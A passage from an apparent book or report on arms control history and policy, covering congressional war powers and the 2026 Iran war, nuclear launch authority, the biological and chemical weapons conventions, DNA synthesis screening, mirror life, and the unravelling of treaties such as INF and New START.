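Presidents have also very narrowly interpreted "hostilities", which the law does not define. In 2011 the Obama administration said the bombing of Libya was too limited to count. Other administrations have treated a series of attacks as separate operations, each with its own time limit.

Courts have declined to settle disputes between Congress and the president over military action. When members of Congress sued over American military advisers in El Salvador, a federal judge ruled in 1982 that Congress had to decide whether the advisers' deployment amounted to hostilities, and noted that it had not acted. A suit over the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia also failed. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that judges generally want to see Congress as a body opposing the president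 and a plaintiff who has personally suffered harm.

The War Powers Resolution has had some effect. Presidents got congressional approval for the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, but no court has ever enforced the law's 60-day limit.

### Congress and the war with Iran

On 21 June 2025 American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites without congressional authorisation. Six days later the Senate rejected a resolution to stop further attacks, by 47 votes to 53. On 28 February 2026 President Donald Trump began a much larger war. He reported it to Congress on 2 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 1 May. That day he wrote that the hostilities had "terminated", citing a ceasefire in place since 7 April. Yet the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April. Anderson points out that the law covers clearly imminent fighting as well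 as actual fighting, which makes Trump's argument hard to sustain.

Opponents of the war forced one vote after another.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For–against ending the war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Failed |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Failed |
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Moved a joint resolution out of committee, but it later stalled |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Adopted a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed |
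| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Adopted a new resolution |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | Failed on a separate measure |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Failed |

The June resolution was the first of its kind to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). The White House had already argued in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) that the resolution had no legal force under *Chadha*. Trump ignored it, Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. In July he told Congress that military action had restarted on the 7th. By the administration's reasoning, this started a new 60-day clock, which ran out in September.

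By early December the war had killed more than 3,400 people in Iran and at least 23 American troops, according to Common Dreams' *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional*. An Iranian-American group and relatives of people killed have asked a federal court to declare the war unconstitutional. The June vote gives a court firmer evidence of a clash between Congress and the president than judges had in the older cases, but the plaintiffs must still show that they have a right to sue.

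Anderson thinks the War Powers Resolution still has some effect, because presidents adjust their operations to appear to comply, and because a missed deadline gives members of the president's party a reason to break with him. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, broke with the president in April over a missed deadline. These effects are modest, since the law was supposed to stop unauthorised wars after two months.

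Congress's strongest power is still its control of spending, as it was for the English Parliament in the 1690s. The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by mid-November (Hindustan Times, *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*, 2026). On 1 December three Democratic senators proposed cutting off the funds in a spending bill due by 11 December (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Anderson calculates in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) that they will be far short of the votes to override a veto. They would have to put the limit in a bill that Trump needs. Madison's two-year rule on army funding was meant for roughly this situation, but members of Congress find it hard to refuse money to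 troops who are already fighting.

### Proposals to share the nuclear decision

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit would not constrain a nuclear strike, which could be over within the 48 hours the president has to report it. In October 2017, as Trump threatened North Korea, about 30 members of Congress from both parties asked for a briefing on launch authority, according to NPR's *Why President Trump Has Exclusive Authority To Order A Nuclear Strike* (2017). That November, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing on the subject by either chamber's foreign affairs committee in about forty years. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told the senators that officers could refuse an illegal order. Asked what would happen then, he said he did not know exactly. The witnesses were wary of changing the law quickly, and Congress did not change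 it.

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had already proposed a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike. The president could still retaliate without Congress, so the need for speed is not an argument against the bill. The more serious objections are that allies such as Japan and South Korea rely partly on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first, and that a public debate in Congress would warn an enemy. It is also unclear whether Congress has the power to impose this limit. Mulligan's *Can Congress Limit President's Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons* quotes William Rehnquist, later the chief justice, who called congressional war powers "the most difficult area of all of the Constitution".

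In 2018, two law and security scholars, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, suggested a smaller change. Before a first strike, the secretary of defence would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This check would be quick and secret, but the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. Another proposal is to stop planning to fire silo missiles before enemy warheads land. Submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate days later, so a president would not have to decide within minutes whether to act on a warning that might be false. But the United States might lose most of its silo missiles.

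A law restricting first use might bind a president better than the War Powers Resolution has. Courts take years to hear a case, but officers would have to carry out a launch order at once, and a clear statute would give them firmer grounds to refuse. However, a president could claim an enemy attack was imminent, and few officers would be in a position to contradict him.

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December Congress made it American policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Neither government gave up anything it was known to want, and the Lima agreement had no means of verification. It also did not address how many people should decide, so a president acting alone would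 comply with it.

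## Biological and chemical weapons, 1969–2026

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons, meaning germs prepared for use against people, animals or crops, and limit its biological research to defence. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He made both decisions on his own authority, just as he and every president since Truman could have ordered a nuclear attack, and he asked for nothing in return.

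In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American forces released germs that infected caged monkeys many miles downwind. But Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons too slow and unpredictable for battle, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little need of them. The advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. Nixon kept roughly 30,000 tons of chemical agent and promised only that the United States would not use lethal gas first.

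### A treaty without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs, and diplomats went on discussing them together for forty years. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with germs separately, because armies cared much more about keeping gas. The Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to abolish an entire class of weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

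The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. An early British draft would have let the United Nations investigate alleged attacks, but the final text sent complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American government accepted this because it had already given up its biological weapons and doubted that inspection could work.

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, and it expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently never believed the Americans had ended their own programme, and leading biologists told the government new genetic techniques would make better weapons. Ken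 Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, said one plant in Kazakhstan could make about 300 tons of anthrax agent in ten months if war came.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly accused them of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. They mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind of the laboratory. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

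Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to stop. Russia then let British and American teams visit some of the civilian sites, but never the military laboratories.

Members of the convention then began negotiating an inspection protocol. By 2001 they had a long draft with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected cheating. In July the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defence laboratories. The worry about secrets is common with inspections, but it may have been better founded in this case than other governments knew. That September *The New York Times* reported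 that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do it, and were testing a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

The talks have never fully recovered. In 2022 the members created a working group to strengthen the convention, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes its slow progress. The group decides by consensus. By August 2026 it had used 50 working days and agreed about 90 per cent of the text of its draft report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session adopted only a short procedural report. The last session was due to open on 7 December, ahead of a review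 conference in 2027. Even a complete agreement would mostly set up further bodies to discuss verification and science.

CBW Events nevertheless gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than people had feared. This is plausible, but Nixon's advisers had good military reasons for disliking biological weapons, and most other generals probably shared them. South Africa, a member since 1975, ran a secret programme in the 1980s that made germs and poisons to kill its opponents. American officials now say that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny.

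### Twenty more years for chemical weapons

The 1972 convention required its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Both superpowers had tens of thousands of tons of them, and the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops from 1983, and in March 1988 it used them on the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. Iraq was a party to the Geneva Protocol, but other governments did little, largely because many did not want Iran to win.

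In 1984 the United States proposed "anywhere, anytime" inspections to verify a ban on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev accepted in 1987, but the Americans then settled for less, as they did for the same reason in that year's talks on medium-range missiles. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997, 82 years after the chlorine attack at Ypres. It has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed it, and Israel signed but did not ratify it.

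Each member must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both. It must also declare civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals, because many ingredients of nerve agents have ordinary uses in pesticides, plastics or ink. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, routinely inspect the weapons storage sites, factories and civilian plants, and watch the destruction.

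A member that suspects another of hiding something can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The accused country cannot refuse, but it can cover unrelated equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and a search that found nothing would help the accused country.

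| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Voluntary in practice | Compulsory |
| Inspections | None | Routine, plus challenge on demand |
| Permanent staff | About 4 | About 500 |
| Who hears complaints | UN Security Council | The OPCW's council and members |

Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tons of chemical agent between them. Russia, with about 40,000 tons, finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023 at a plant in Kentucky, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, because burning or neutralising old nerve gas safely was very slow and people living near the sites opposed the incinerators. Both countries spent billions of dollars on the work, which foreign inspectors monitored. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military appeal by then,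 but this is still far more disarmament than any nuclear treaty has achieved.

### Why gas is easier to check than germs

Much of the difference between the treaties comes from the weapons. An army needs a lot of gas: the chlorine attack at Ypres took 170 tons, whereas the Sverdlovsk leak killed 66 people with perhaps a gram of spores. Making gas by the ton takes a sizeable plant, corrosion-resistant equipment and large purchases of particular ingredients, and can leave residue in soil and concrete for years. Stocks also have to exist before a war starts, so inspectors can count them.

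Because bacteria multiply, a government can keep a small vial of each strain, grow a dangerous quantity in days or weeks in the same kind of tank that a vaccine factory uses, and then sterilise the tank. Scientists also need the most dangerous germs to make vaccines, so finding anthrax in a laboratory proves little, and much depends on what its owners intend. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 described a similar problem with inspecting nuclear factories, but a uranium plant is hard to hide.

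After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, but they still needed four years to make it admit to a biological weapons programme. Trade records exposed the programme by showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could have used. A biological weapons ban can therefore be verified, but in Iraq this took powers that no government would accept without first losing a war.

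Chemical companies also helped negotiators design inspections and let them rehearse in working factories. Drug companies were much more worried about losing trade secrets, and the American government listened to them.

Inspectors lose their advantage in checking for gas when an attacker needs only a little of it. In March 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had also tried to spread anthrax, but used a harmless strain. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but had no law against making sarin, and it passed one the following month. The convention requires its members to pass such laws, which extend its ban to groups like Aum. Laws do less to stop people who have lawful access to dangerous agents. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI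 concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, but outside experts thought the scientific evidence against him inconclusive.

### Syria and Novichok

On 21 August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. The United States threatened to bomb Bashar al-Assad's government, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks to avoid the strikes. By mid-2014 the OPCW had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tons of chemicals from Syria while the war continued.

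Syria had not handed over everything, and its forces kept using gas. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts that repeated UN and OPCW investigations concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine. Syria and its ally Russia denied it. Water plants need chlorine, so no treaty could abolish it, but the convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon when someone uses it as one.

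Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end a UN investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2018 a majority of OPCW members gave the organisation itself the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's vote, the first time they had done this to a member. None of this removed Assad's hidden weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government opened the sites to inspectors. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Assad had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW suspects about 100 more. In May 2026 inspectors announced that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and in July the OPCW restored Syria's vote.

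Inspectors suspected for years that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false, but they could not search the country without the government's cooperation. They found the undeclared weapons only after Assad's government fell. Still, the 1,300 tons of chemicals removed in 2014 could have killed many more people than the later attacks did.

The Novichok case involved much smaller amounts. Soviet chemists developed this family of nerve agents from the 1970s, and Russia never declared them. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, somebody smeared Novichok on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison.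 In 2020, the OPCW also confirmed a Novichok-type poison in the blood of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

Britain blames Russia for both attacks. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* also accuses Russia of systematically using riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine, and says it very probably poisoned Navalny with another toxin in 2024. Russia denies the charges. In 2019 OPCW members added Novichok agents to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, their first change to that list, but they have not suspended Russia's vote.

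Scharre and Lamberth count the chemical and biological bans among the most successful arms control agreements, despite violations. This seems right for the chemical ban. Gas caused a very small share of the roughly half a million deaths in the Syrian war, and no army has since used it on the scale that Iraq did. The biological ban is harder to judge, because its largest known violation went on for almost twenty years before anyone outside the country responsible could prove it.

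### The pause in genetic engineering, 1974–76

In 1973 the American biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer cut up DNA from different sources, joined the pieces and put the result into bacteria, which copied it. This technique, recombinant DNA, let biologists move almost any gene into a microbe. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already postponed an experiment after colleagues warned that it might put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut.

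In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses. The pause seems to have held. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end it. They agreed to match the safety measures to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines.

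That was three years from the first working demonstration to a rule that the main users obeyed, faster than for any weapon since 1863. Only a few hundred people could do the experiments, most of them knew one another, and waiting did little more than delay their work. They also feared that politicians would impose something worse. The NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing grants, as it did to Martin Cline, a doctor who tested genetic treatments on patients abroad in 1980 without permission. The NIH loosened the rules when the risks turned out to be smaller than feared.

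The scientists had brought accidents under control in laboratories that depended on public money, but private companies followed the guidelines only voluntarily. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left weapons off the agenda, and could not have controlled them anyway. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat to use the same techniques in weapons.

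### Screening mail-order DNA

By the end of the twentieth century, biologists could order DNA from companies that made it from its written sequence, instead of cutting it out of an organism. In 2002 researchers announced that they had built live poliovirus this way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the US screening practices that followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. In one scare, in 2006, a company sold a newspaper a fragment of smallpox DNA without proper checks.

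DNA manufacturers that screen their orders compare each one with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they investigate the customer before deciding whether to fill it. The main manufacturers agreed on common standards, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, because a firm that skips the checks can win orders that careful firms turn away. Manufacturers have therefore asked Congress to regulate them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter that they signed in June 2026 with the heads of leading artificial intelligence companies.

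In April 2024 the White House published the OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which was due to require, a year later, that researchers with federal money buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stronger replacement within 90 days, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal agency has tested. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run a job until a screener has approved it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university. The policy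 takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the synthetic poliovirus.

The American rules on synthetic DNA do not cover buyers without federal money. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens is done without it, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and the rules would not cover a terrorist either. Suppliers that also sell to universities may find it simpler to screen everyone, but the rules do not require it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, warns that somebody could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them up. Another expert in the same article points out that the rules leave out the DNA printers that laboratories already own. Artificial intelligence can also help design a dangerous sequence that does not resemble any known one.

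Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening of nucleic acid orders to the whole American market. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain has voluntary guidance, the EU has proposed a law with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled. China and India have no national policy, although some large Chinese manufacturers follow the industry's standards. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could reach about half of the world's orders, because foreign companies want American customers. That would help against careless suppliers, but a determined buyer could still order from a company that does not screen.

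### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life, a whole organism made of mirror-image molecules, does not exist. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away.

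*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis thought mirror organisms would be safe to experiment with because they could not interact with other life. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued the opposite in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

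The scientists argue that immune systems, which recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, would probably miss a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other microbes that feed on bacteria would mostly be unable to attack it either. It could live on the few kinds of nutrients that have no handedness, which are plentiful inside animals and plants. *Microbial Primer* concludes that a mirror bacterium could therefore be extremely dangerous without making any toxin. It also concludes that new drugs would not reduce the risk enough, and nor would secure laboratories, because germs have escaped from them before. The scientists want nobody to create mirror life unless new evidence shows it to be safe.

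According to the record of a British government meeting in January 2025, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to matter, but if they don't, the harm could be enormous. RAND researchers argue in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the usual approach of adjusting rules as problems appear would fail here, because it might already be too late to contain the first successful experiment.

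Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists reports and conferences from several other countries and UNESCO. These are advice, and no treaty adds binding limits. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror germ made as a weapon, but it allows peaceful research, which would include a scientist's attempt to build a mirror cell.

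Biologists also disagree about where research towards mirror life should stop. Some want to make a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because it would make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce. Making one would also be among the hardest steps towards a living mirror cell. A ban on only the finished organism would leave companies free to develop nearly all the parts, but extending it to the ribosome would deprive them of a tool they want for making drugs.

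## The loss of treaties and the retreat of democracy, 1991–2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention was one of several large agreements that governments reached as the Cold War ended. For about ten years, governments limited or abolished weapons faster than ever before. Since 2002 they have dropped many of those limits, usually by giving notice and withdrawing, as the treaties allowed.

### The gains of the 1990s

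The world had roughly 50,000 nuclear warheads at the end of 1991. By January 2026 it had about 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). START explains part of the fall, but it did not require anyone to dismantle warheads. The United States and Russia dismantled most of theirs because they no longer needed so many. The United States also paid for much of the work in Russia. Over twenty years it bought 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, to fuel American power stations.

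Armies in Europe shrank too. In November 1990 NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It allowed each alliance up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 heavy guns, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Within five years the members had scrapped or converted more than 50,000 weapons, and each side's inspectors could count the other's remaining weapons.

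Anti-personnel mines, which go off under the weight of a foot, were harder to limit because they were cheap and nearly every army had them. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians and many of them years after the fighting. A 1980 treaty restricted how armies could lay them, and in May 1996 governments tightened it only slightly, because every party had to agree. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments, without having warned his allies, to return before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

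The negotiators avoided the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, where any member could block a text. The United States asked for exceptions, above all for the mines protecting South Korea. The other governments refused, so it stayed out, as did Russia, China, India and Pakistan. On 3 December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's challenge, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty. That was unusually quick, but the ban came more than fifty years after armies began laying such mines by the million in the Second World War. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have risen since with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

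### Missile defence, European armies and medium-range missiles

Scharre and Lamberth observe that some agreements succeed only until technology or politics changes. Both had changed by December 2001, when President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed each side to defend one site, but Bush wanted to protect the whole country from the few missiles that North Korea or Iran might one day have. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 agreement that had never taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

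The American missile defences consist of a few dozen interceptors and could not stop a large Russian attack, but Russia has used them to justify new weapons that could get round any defence. One of these, the heavy Sarmat missile, is more than eight years late and has failed in most of its test launches, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). In 2025 President Trump announced a far bigger system, the Golden Dome, partly based in space, with cost estimates running from $175 billion to over $500 billion. The 1972 treaty had rested on a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and China and Russia complained in a joint statement that the plan denied any such link, according to a Chinese state news report, ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025).

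The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe became outdated when former Warsaw Pact members began joining NATO. In 1999 the parties agreed on limits for each country, but NATO governments would not ratify them until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Putin suspended Russia's participation in December 2007, citing the delay in ratification and NATO's expansion, and Russia stopped accepting inspections. Russia formally left in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

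The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile could not reach 500 kilometres and that American launchers in Romania broke the treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as agreed, so neither side could use them to check the other's claims. NATO's members accepted the American account. Washington also had reason to leave because China was not a party and most of its land-based missiles were within the banned ranges. Russia has since fired the Oreshnik, a new missile that the treaty would have banned, at Ukraine with non-nuclear warheads and deployed it in Belarus.

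### Mines on the Russian border

Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and it has laid mines heavily in Ukraine. Five of its neighbours concluded that they needed mines to slow an invasion. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland had left by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had already left the convention banning cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller ones, in March 2025. According to SIPRI, it was the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian arms treaty.

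The governments leaving the Mine Ban Treaty had given up weapons under it. Finland, which shares a border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia, destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. These governments also had a reason to leave early, since a member that is at war when its six months' notice ends cannot leave until the war is over. This rule kept Ukraine from leaving. In 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow, and SIPRI lists Ukraine among the countries that allegedly used mines that year.

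### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged detailed data every six months. The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which Joe Biden and Putin used in 2021, so it could not last beyond 5 February 2026.

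Verification failed well before then. The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. He said it made no sense to admit American inspectors to bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned this down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) by the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such treaties. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that included China.

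| Country | Total warheads, including retired | Usable warheads | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| World | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

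These are SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. The American and Russian figures for deployed warheads are above 1,550 partly because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025. Either country could now move warheads from storage onto missiles that have room for them, much faster than it could build new missiles. Outsiders would find this harder to notice because the treaty's official figures have stopped too.

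### Why two rivals cannot ignore a third

The New START limits worked while the United States and Russia had so many more warheads than anyone else that they could disregard the other arsenals. China's arsenal has grown from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though far fewer warheads for them.

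If the United States wanted as many usable warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, Britain and France together, no pair of numbers would satisfy both governments unless the smaller arsenals were zero. China has 620, and Britain and France have 515 between them. If Russia had 4,400, the United States would want 5,020. Russia would then want 5,535, so the United States would want 6,155, and each further round would add 1,135 to both.

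Neither government has formally adopted this standard, and it may be the wrong one. A country that only wants to be able to retaliate needs enough warheads that would survive an attack, and a few hundred on submarines might be enough, whatever China builds. But American planners also aim at enemy missiles, so every new Chinese silo gives them another target. According to SIPRI, as reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, nuclear advocates in the United States are pressing for changes to US forces in response to China.

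China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. A treaty fixing present numbers would give China a permanently inferior position, as the Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan. Equal limits for all three would either permit a huge Chinese build-up or require very deep American and Russian cuts. Inspections are also a problem because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, monitoring can show an enemy where to strike. This danger is greater for a small arsenal, since an attacker has fewer weapons to find. Russia has long said that British and French weapons must count if China's do.

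### New York and Shenzhen, 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it and decide by consensus. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put the final draft forward. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

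This time the main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on it, according to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START.

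Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and thinks future ones should not focus on such issues. That might help a conference agree on a text, but it would not answer the complaint of countries without the bomb that the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament when they joined the treaty and are now improving their arsenals instead.

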